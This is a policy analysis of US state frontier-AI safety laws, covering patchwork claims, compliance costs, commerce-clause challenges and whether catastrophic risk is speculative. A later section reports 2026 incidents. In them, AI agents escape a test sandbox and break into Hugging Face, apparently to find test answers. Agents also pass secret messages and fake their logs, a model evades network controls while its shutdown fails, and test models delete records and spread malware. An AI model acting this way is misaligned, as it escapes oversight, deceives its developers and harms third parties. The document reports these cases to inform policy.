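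Ball would object that government rules on how to reduce these risks are "likely to cause more problems than they solve", since the technology is too new for officials to know what to require. This is a serious objection to detailed standards, but a weaker one to outside checks on whether companies do what they promised. There is already some evidence that disclosure requirements alone can achieve little. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and generally. He thinks California has no realistic way to make the company disclose more.

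The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of 2026, combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws regulating AI development. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, mainly because it would let a federal agency write detailed rules. He used auditing as an example. Illinois's catastrophic-risk law requires outside audits, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and remove those that did poor work. He doubted that Illinois could do this for technology companies based elsewhere.

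Bullock still opposed the draft as written. He would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents replace state rules on the same subjects. But he expected courts to read the ban broadly enough to override parts of Texas's AI law and perhaps state laws on children's chatbots. He worried more about laws that states had not yet written, because stronger models in 2027 or 2028 might justify measures that no legislature would pass in 2026.

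Congress could also set a federal minimum that states may exceed. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg proposes this for subjects including existential safety and national security, arguing that several governments will notice more problems than one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised the draft bill's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". A federal minimum would address the fear that Congress will pass rules that are too weak. But companies could still face several sets of rules, and sparing them that was the main benefit Cruz and Sacks wanted from preemption.

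### Three questions that divide the positions

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the catastrophic-risk laws could conflict with one another, because the original RAISE Act and a Michigan bill defined the covered models and companies differently from SB 53. After Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act were agreed, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the act "harmonizes directly with existing rules".

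People in the debate also disagree about whether the danger is real enough to justify a law. Ball, Frazier, Amodei and Bores all think it is, though they differ over what the law should require and who should write it. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that fears of overregulation were as "speculative" at that point as fears of existential risk, since the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers.

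Finally, the two sides disagree about whose interests the laws serve. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had argued in June that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic from competition. Wiener said that the White House and Republican leaders in Congress opposed state laws in order to protect "the companies that are helping them and supporting them".

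## Did catastrophic-risk laws create a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption usually measured the patchwork by the number of AI bills in state legislatures, which Sacks put at over 1,000. But most bills fail, and companies only have to comply with those that become law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, counts 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 up to 21 November, of which states had enacted 136. Only 26 of the new laws (19 percent of those enacted and about 2 percent of the bills introduced) put specific duties on private companies that build AI systems ("developers") or use them in their business ("deployers").

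Most of the other 110 laws penalise particular uses of AI, especially deepfakes, or bind only government agencies. Some set up study committees. Even the 26 are mostly narrow. One Oregon law stops AI systems from using nurses' job titles, and a California law makes food delivery platforms let customers reach a human. Ten of the 26 apply mainly to developers and 16 to deployers. SB 53 is the only catastrophic-risk law among the 26.

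These figures depend on some debatable choices. MultiState defines AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars and facial recognition. It counts New York's paired House and Senate bills separately when legislators introduce them but only once when they become law, which makes the share enacted look a little smaller. Another analyst might count slightly more or fewer than 26 laws, but not close to 1,000. MultiState's count leaves out a Texas law, described in the same analysis, that requires AI apps and websites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a request. It includes a New Mexico law that only requires the state's nursing board to write standards.

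*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. It used data from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only 33 of the laws (12 percent), from 12 states, regulated developers or deployers. MultiState's 26 laws from 2025 alone come from 13 states, so Hayden must have used a stricter test.

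Hayden concluded that the states were moving towards a consensus, not in "fifty different directions" as Sacks had said. The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because states can share a concern about chatbots and still write incompatible rules for them. Hayden acknowledged that the laws differ in their definitions and language, and companies have to comply with the wording of each law.

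Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had questioned the same headline number during the Senate fight over the moratorium. After looking through the bills and other people's analyses, Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, made three rough estimates:

- About 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI.
- About 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers.
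- About 80 percent of state bills never become law.

Out of 1,000 bills, that leaves 600 about AI, 60 with requirements for developers, and 12 that become law. The same calculation for MultiState's 1,136 bills gives about 14 laws, not far from the ten developer laws MultiState found. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 80 percent failure rate describes state bills in general, and bills that regulate developers may fail more often because companies lobby against them. If they passed at the 12 percent rate MultiState found for AI bills, the estimate would fall from 14 to about eight. Adler gave a separate figure for frontier AI, saying he would be surprised if more than 40 or so proposed bills mattered in a given year.

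Other researchers got different totals by defining an AI bill differently. Winters and Weiland (2025) gave a count in *Debunking The Deregulators*, published by the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the moratorium. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covered only bills that could affect private companies. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* later gave full-year totals.

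| Count for 2025 | What it includes | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, to 21 November | Anything related to AI | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState, full year | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| Winters and Weiland, to 11 August | Anything in a Vanderbilt University database of AI bills | 1,065 | 219 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 20, including some awaiting signature |
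| IAPP tracker, to July, as Winters and Weiland report it | General rules for private companies, not limited to one industry | 56 | 6 |

Winters and Weiland counted far more laws than MultiState even though their count ended three months earlier, so the broad totals are not very reliable. Counts limited to private companies range from 6 to 26 laws.

Two of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, or a little over 1 percent, addressed catastrophic risk. They were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed after MultiState's November count. Illinois enacted a third on 6 July 2026. As of October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed the same three states.

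Supporters of preemption also worried about the laws states might pass next, so the low count alone doesn't answer the question. MultiState counted 99 state AI laws in 2024 and 136 in the first eleven months of 2025. States went from no catastrophic-risk laws to three in less than a year. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, found bills on catastrophic risk in five more states: Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

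The complaint that "blue states" were making the rules also fits these laws better than AI laws in general. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, while 62 percent of the 219 AI laws in the Consumer Federation's count came from states that Trump won in 2024.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

In July 2025, there was good reason to predict a patchwork of contradictory state laws, which can cause more trouble than a larger number of identical ones. The Carnegie Endowment noted that month that legislators in California, New York and Michigan were considering frontier AI bills with different requirements, and that New York's would have barred the release of some models.

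New York then rewrote its law to match California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this an example of the "Sacramento effect", in which other states copy California. The table compares what the two laws require of a large developer covered by both, using the texts from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | What a company must do |
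|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same, but describe it "in detail" | Write one document to New York's level of detail |
| Changes to the framework | Publish them with reasons within 30 days | The same | Publish once |
| Report on each new model | Publish by the day of release | The same | Publish once |
| Risks from internal use | Send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but New York must agree to another schedule | File in both states |
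| Safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | File in both states, by New York's deadline |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same | Alert the relevant authorities once |
| Honesty about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false statement | The same | Tell the truth once, with possible fines in two states |
| Ownership and contacts | No equivalent | File a statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs | File in New York only |
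| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate, and provide a way to report | No equivalent | Follow California's rules |

A company could obey both laws on every point in the table. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ most, but a report filed within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. But New York's 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the company may have to report before it understands what went wrong. Both laws let it correct the report later.

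New York's ownership statement has no counterpart in California. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day. This requirement adds work, but it does not conflict with anything California requires.

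The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), nonetheless calls the act "another unique state standard". The firm acknowledges that New York uses California's thresholds and repeats its language on frameworks and transparency reports, but treats the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure.

The laws could still diverge. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California raised its computing threshold and New York did not, some companies would have duties in only one state. Regulators and courts could also interpret identical wording differently, as Frazier warned before New York passed its bill.

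Illinois followed California's and New York's definitions, thresholds and structure, but also required independent audits and internal reporting channels for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies have until 2028 to start the audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) calls the three states' laws "very similar" apart from the audits, but the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois act as adding to an "emerging patchwork".

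Both descriptions are fair. An annual audit is a substantial new cost, but a company can still comply with California's and New York's laws. State laws would conflict if, for example, another state required a different kind of audit or rejected the auditor that Illinois had accepted.

Some of the bills in other states would create more variety. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that the Massachusetts bill copied California's text, while those in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah added plans for protecting children. Michigan's was closer to the original RAISE Act and included an outside auditor. So far, the stricter approaches have mostly failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's requirement for a way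 to shut a model down completely. According to the paper, states broadly agree on how to govern frontier models, but their bills differ over which companies and risks to cover.

### What compliance costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who supported the moratorium, estimated the work needed to comply with the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He put it at 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier developer in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in later years. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first-year estimate is equivalent to about half to one and a half full-time jobs.

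Rinehart got these figures by asking several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours. He had tried a similar method on three other AI measures that had official estimates, and found that the models often gave initial costs similar to the official ones but higher continuing costs. Neither kind of estimate measures what a company spent. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's cost was hard to predict, but it might equally mean that language models are poor at this task.

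The estimate also seems to concern an older draft. Rinehart published it on 11 June 2025, the day before the bill passed, and described a bill with third-party audits, whistleblower protection and fines of 5 to 15 percent of computing costs. The bill that passed had fines of up to $30 million and no whistleblower protection. The law that takes effect in 2027 is less demanding still, so its paperwork may well take less time. But the estimate covers only hours of work and omits the cost of delaying a release or changing a product.

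Even taken at face value, the estimates imply a small cost for a company subject to the full duties. At $200 an hour, an illustrative rate that is not Rinehart's, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of a developer's $500 million revenue. If three states each required that much separate work, the cost would be about $1.7 million, or 0.3 percent. If fifty did, it would be $28 million, or nearly 6 percent.

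The three frontier laws accept much the same documents, so complying with them costs far less than it would if fifty states passed such laws and companies could not reuse their work. The patchwork charge would be serious in that case. Much of the work also predates the laws, since the California and New York legislatures both stated in their findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Those companies would pay only for any additional requirements.

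### Start-ups and the thresholds

The thresholds weaken the argument that catastrophic-risk laws are hardest on small companies. Few start-ups can afford to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a start-up that did would have only the lighter reporting duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

These laws would not usually cover a start-up that adapts another company's model either. The threshold for a frontier model counts computing power used in later fine-tuning, which worried some critics because a modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a start-up that uses little to adapt an existing model appears to be exempt.

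The Free State Foundation, a think tank that supports preemption, argues in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) that a company could in theory face 51 laws on the same activity, counting the District of Columbia, and that start-ups would struggle most to comply. The paper covers all state AI laws, and its argument is stronger for rules on chatbots, hiring or pricing, which can apply to a company of any size, than for laws that exempt nearly every start-up.

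*New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, says that most small companies will not be regulated directly but may face more questions from customers and suppliers about how they manage AI risk. For example, a large bank might ask a start-up for safety documents before buying its software, even if the law does not require them.

The thresholds could also change. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass even a fixed computing threshold. A start-up has some reason to worry about later laws, even if SB 53 requires little or nothing of it.

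Both states combine the revenues of companies under common control when applying the revenue threshold, so a start-up controlled by a large technology company could be subject to the full duties. An ordinary minority investment would not have that effect.

### Fifty sets of rules, or one state's rules for everyone

Cruz, Sacks and Krishnan also objected that one strict state could set policy for the whole country. This is nearly the opposite of the patchwork objection. If a company follows California's rules everywhere, it no longer has to manage fifty different sets of rules, but people in other states live under a policy made in California.

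Frazier and Thierer complained that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York felt entitled to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Dunne (2026), who was more sympathetic to the state laws, expected much the same outcome. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicted that many frontier developers would follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers were. Global companies had done this with the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, to avoid running separate systems for separate markets. Dunne thought California, New York and Illinois might together create a national standard in practice.

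This complaint fits SB 53 better than the patchwork charge does, but how much it matters depends on what the state requires. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety rules. People in other states can read those rules too, and any delay to a release would come from a commitment the company chose to make. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have had much larger effects in other states. If New York had barred a model as unreasonably dangerous, its developer might have had to hold it back nationwide or try to keep New Yorkers from using it. The complaint was therefore strongest against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the original RAISE Act, which New York replaced before it took effect.

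Illinois's audits fall somewhere in between. If an auditor finds a weakness in a company's safety procedures, the company might change them for everyone, but the state does not decide which models the company can release.

### The interstate-commerce argument

Few people on either side dispute that Congress could override SB 53 with a national law on frontier models. It is much harder to argue that courts should strike down a state law when Congress has not acted.

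That argument relies on the dormant commerce clause. A challenger could say that SB 53 favours local companies, regulates what happens in other states, or places a burden on national commerce that far exceeds its local benefits.

The claim that SB 53 favours California developers looks weak, because the law applies to developers wherever they are based. Many of the largest are in California, so the state is regulating its own industry at least as much as anyone else's.

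The claim about other states is more intuitive, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were outside the state, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating them. The Court held that a law's practical effects in other states do not by themselves make it unconstitutional. SB 53's defenders can apply the same reasoning to a developer that changes its safety procedures to do business in California.

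A challenger could point to one difference between pigs and frontier models. A farmer can, at some expense, raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. A developer can offer different products in different states, but it cannot easily train and test a frontier model one way for Californians and another for everyone else. New York's law partly addresses this by covering only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, though that probably includes nearly every major model.

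The remaining claim relies on the *Pike* test, which compares a law's burden on commerce with its benefits. Such a challenge is still possible, since four of the nine justices in the pork case would have let the producers try to prove that California's law burdened commerce too heavily. But the current evidence on costs does not help a challenger much. Three similar laws that mainly require documents are a lighter burden than fifty conflicting ones, and a court would have to find that burden clearly excessive compared with the benefit of preventing mass casualties. The challenge would become easier if states adopted incompatible audit requirements or definitions.

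Trump's December order did not change any of this, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that both California's and New York's requirements still applied. In August 2026, the Justice Department did support a challenge to a state AI law, brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, but the law was Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

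## Was the harm speculative?

In this debate, calling a harm "speculative" can mean that it is unprecedented (it has never happened), unsupported (nobody has evidence that it could happen), or unquantifiable (nobody can make a defensible estimate of how likely it is). A harm can be one of these without being the others. For example, in June 1945 nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon, but the physicists at Los Alamos had good evidence that one would work.

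In July 2024, Cruz called AI's existential dangers "theoretical" on the grounds that nobody had seen them happen. That was true, but it showed only that the dangers were unprecedented. To conclude that Congress should leave them alone, he also had to assume that they were unsupported or too unlikely to justify a law, and he gave no evidence for either.

The draft order went further, calling the premise of SB 53 a "purely speculative suspicion". The word "purely" makes the claim false if there was any evidence of the danger. The draft also quoted the wrong part of the law. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the concern that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk" comes from a finding about models that smaller companies may build in the future, which legislators gave as a reason they might need another law later. For the frontier models that SB 53 covers, they relied on testimony at hearings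 and an expert report to the governor.

The charge that the harm was speculative is hardest to answer when it rests on the difficulty of estimating the risk, but neither Cruz nor the White House emphasized that difficulty much. Musk's 20 percent figure for killer robots was a personal guess, and nobody has a reliable way to produce a better one.

### The case against legislating early

Opponents of early legislation can argue, without denying the danger, that legislators who do not yet understand a harm will probably measure the wrong things. A catastrophic-risk law has to define which models it covers and which events companies must report, and these definitions are partly guesses if nobody has seen the harm. Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that a law covering only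 the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A smaller model might be just as dangerous while everyone assumed that the state had the problem under control.

The burdens of such a law are also more certain than its benefits. Companies have to hire lawyers and write reports as soon as it takes effect, whether or not the danger is real, and legislators give it time they could spend on something else. Democrats raised this objection as well as Republicans. In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* quotes their complaint that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. The article replies that California already had laws on several of these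 subjects.

A mistaken rule can also last, because companies that have already paid to comply with it have less reason to campaign for its repeal, and auditors and consultants may earn their living from it. Even Bullock, who defends the state laws, accepts that early rules can be hard to undo. The record so far is more encouraging, since Colorado replaced its AI Act and New York rewrote the RAISE Act, but both states did so before the laws took effect, when few people depended on them.

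All of this counts more heavily against SB 1047 than against SB 53, because the public loses a useful product if a developer or a court wrongly decides that a model is too dangerous to release, whereas a company loses only some staff time if a state requires an uninformative report.

### The case against waiting

Legislators can often safely wait for proof of harm. If a car has faulty brakes, the first few accidents reveal the problem, and regulators can order a recall before there are many more. This works because the early harms are small. If somebody started an epidemic with an AI model's help, there might be no smaller harm beforehand to serve as a warning. Bores told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that people who work in national security plan for attacks in advance because they respond better that way.

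In June 2025, Salib argued that language models had gone from "useless curiosities to elite computer programmers" in about four years. At that pace, a legislature that waits for clear evidence may have little time to act on it. He also noted that nearly every AI company agreed its technology could cause the disasters these bills addressed.

The argument against waiting would justify a law against any imaginable disaster unless it also required some evidence that the disaster is possible and a law that costs little compared with the danger. Rinehart's highest first-year estimate for the RAISE Act comes to $562,000 at $200 an hour. If ten developers each spent that much, the total would be $5.6 million. By this rough calculation, a law that prevented only $1 billion disasters would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of one that year by about 0.6 percentage points. For a $1 trillion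 disaster, a reduction of about 0.0006 points would be enough.

The calculation leaves out the value of lives saved and the cost of delayed products. More importantly, nobody knows whether SB 53 reduces the risk by more than either figure. Someone who thinks the danger is real can still doubt that publishing safety frameworks does much to prevent it.

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably reply that the law mainly requires disclosure and so helps to produce the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the AI policy research group GovAI that the Carnegie Endowment also published, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, while those that delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials can then check their claims.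 In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for AI developers.

Disclosure rules are easier to justify under uncertainty because regulators don't need to know how likely a harm is before asking for information, just as a fire inspector doesn't need to know the probability of a fire before asking what a factory keeps in its warehouse. This defence is much weaker for SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which did more than require disclosure.

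### What developers knew in 2025

Some of the evidence on biological weapons came from developers' tests of their own models. On 22 May 2025, the same day the House passed the moratorium, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

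After testing its model, each company could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help someone build a working weapon. Neither had shown that its model could do so, but the test results made the risk more than a suspicion.

The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger because attackers had already used AI to carry one out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its successes, which made the attackers less effective.

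In mid-November, less than a week before the draft order leaked, Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack. Smith (2025) reported for Fortune that the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. On 10 December, the day before Trump signed the final order, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

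By November 2025, "purely speculative" was wrong about AI's role in serious cyberattacks and too strong about biological weapons. Cruz's remark is more defensible because he made it in July 2024, before any of these disclosures. The evidence on both harms, though, came largely from companies describing their own products, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked for independent confirmation.

### AI models in real systems in 2026

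In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In the best-known case, according to KQED, OpenAI turned off its models' safety filters and confined them to an isolated environment to measure how well they could hack. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

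METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another research group. Mission Local reports that copies of the models ("agents") had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the place where others were leaving messages, and 700 joined the attack. The victim and independent researchers had both described what happened, so there was finally confirmation from outside the companies.

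Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected. One model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The same model used a stolen login to reach a security company's database. Another mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third stopped when it realised its target was real.

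When Anthropic disclosed three of these cases in July, it leaned towards seeing them as accidents, since the models had instructions to hack something and a reason to think that nothing around them was real. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned selectively in favour of finishing their task. It had rerun part of the malicious software case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model usually carried on even when it acknowledged that it might do real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

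Anthropic also gave reasons not to exaggerate these cases. Each involved one copy of a model working alone on its assigned task, and the model did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic thought similar behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack, and it searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. But its testing before release had not revealed that its models would act this way.

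In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework.

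The September pause was broader. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

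Both pauses were expensive, so OpenAI probably believed its own warnings. That is only indirect evidence of the danger itself. Still, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes a change since 2023, when OpenAI wrote most of its risk framework and many of the concerns in it were "theoretical scenarios rather than present realities".

### How the incidents compare with SB 53's thresholds

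The table compares the main incidents with SB 53's harm thresholds (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and its list of dangerous conduct by a model.

| Event | Conduct on SB 53's list | Deaths or serious injuries reported | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Cyberattack, but with human supervision | None | Stolen data, no total cost |
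| OpenAI agents' posts on a German website, May 2026 | Possibly evading control | None | About 17,000 posts |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Cyberattack and evading control | None | Break-ins, no total cost |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed July to September 2026 | Cyberattack | None | Stolen data and deleted records, no total cost |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Evading control | None | None |

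No known event has met the thresholds. Nobody has published a full estimate of the damage from these incidents, but it was probably far below SB 53's figure of $1 billion. *One in Four Malicious Breaches Are Now AI-Enabled* (Valverde, 2026) reports IBM's finding that breaches in which attackers used AI cost an average of $6 million, about 0.6% of that figure.

The gap is even wider for the worst scenarios. In GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe considered a cyberattack that cut off electricity to around 100 million people for about a week, which would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. But hackers have already caused more than $1 billion in damage without AI. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world. An AI model would not have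 to enable a new kind of attack to help cause damage on that scale.

The incidents of 2026 make it unreasonable to call the danger unsupported, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control. Models did the kinds of things SB 53 lists, against real targets they had not been told to attack. The evidence on biological weapons remains thinner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This shows that people tried to use Claude in harmful ways, but not that Claude could have enabled them to build a working weapon.

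A catastrophe on SB 53's scale is still unprecedented, so Cruz's observation remains true, and the probability of one still can't be quantified. In a simulation based on one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that the worst of its models took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer ones about 30 percent. Nobody knows how to turn such figures into a yearly chance of mass casualties. The number of known incidents is no better a guide, because it leaves out any that companies missed or didn't disclose.

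Wiener told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong." He has a strong case against those who thought models would not act on their own in this way. The eight groups that asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, for example, had relied on research that played down this danger. But the groups' other point, that nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties, still holds. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought the federal government should be the one to regulate AI.

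### What SB 53 failed to capture

The Hugging Face attack also supported the critics' argument that the state laws measured the wrong things. A state official told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Since nobody had been hurt, the attack could only have been reportable under the category for models that deceive their developers. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would fake their logs. California could therefore have argued that the deception was reportable, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased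 catastrophic risk.

In 2024 Newsom worried that a law based on size would overlook dangerous models. So far the size thresholds have worked reasonably well, because the known incidents involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are among the largest developers. The law failed because it required too little, and its weak point was the definition of an incident. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it would probably have covered the attack, because it did not require anyone to have been hurt. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it too.

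This also weakens the claim that SB 53 produces the missing evidence. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to disclose its part. The outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly disclosed the German website episode only after outside researchers had reconstructed it from deleted pages. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

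The public may see little of what companies report to California. In the text reproduced by AGORA, incident reports and summaries of the risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised totals and summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Officials may learn a good deal from the confidential reports, but outside researchers can't use them to test a company's claims.

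California has started to correct the law. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting, mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Supporters of early legislation can point out that California noticed the fault and began to correct it within a few months, and that it already had a law to build on. Critics can answer that the state is correcting the law by adding to it, as they expected it would once an early law passed.

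## Were "doomers" behind the laws?

"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. David Sacks was the most prominent person to use it in the fight over preemption, and he applied it to predictions and people more than to any particular law. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he meant the forecast that one AI model would start improving itself so quickly that no competitor could catch up. Sacks argued that five American companies kept overtaking one another, that cheap open-source models were close behind, and that models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He also called predictions of mass job losses overhyped.

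Even if Sacks was right about all of this, SB 53 could still be justified, because none of the dangers it covers requires a single runaway model. If five companies have similar models, an attacker has more models to choose from.

By November, Sacks was using "doomer" for the people who fund warnings about AI. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by a few rich donors. The donors belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Some of its members prioritise preventing catastrophes that could end civilisation, including one caused by AI.

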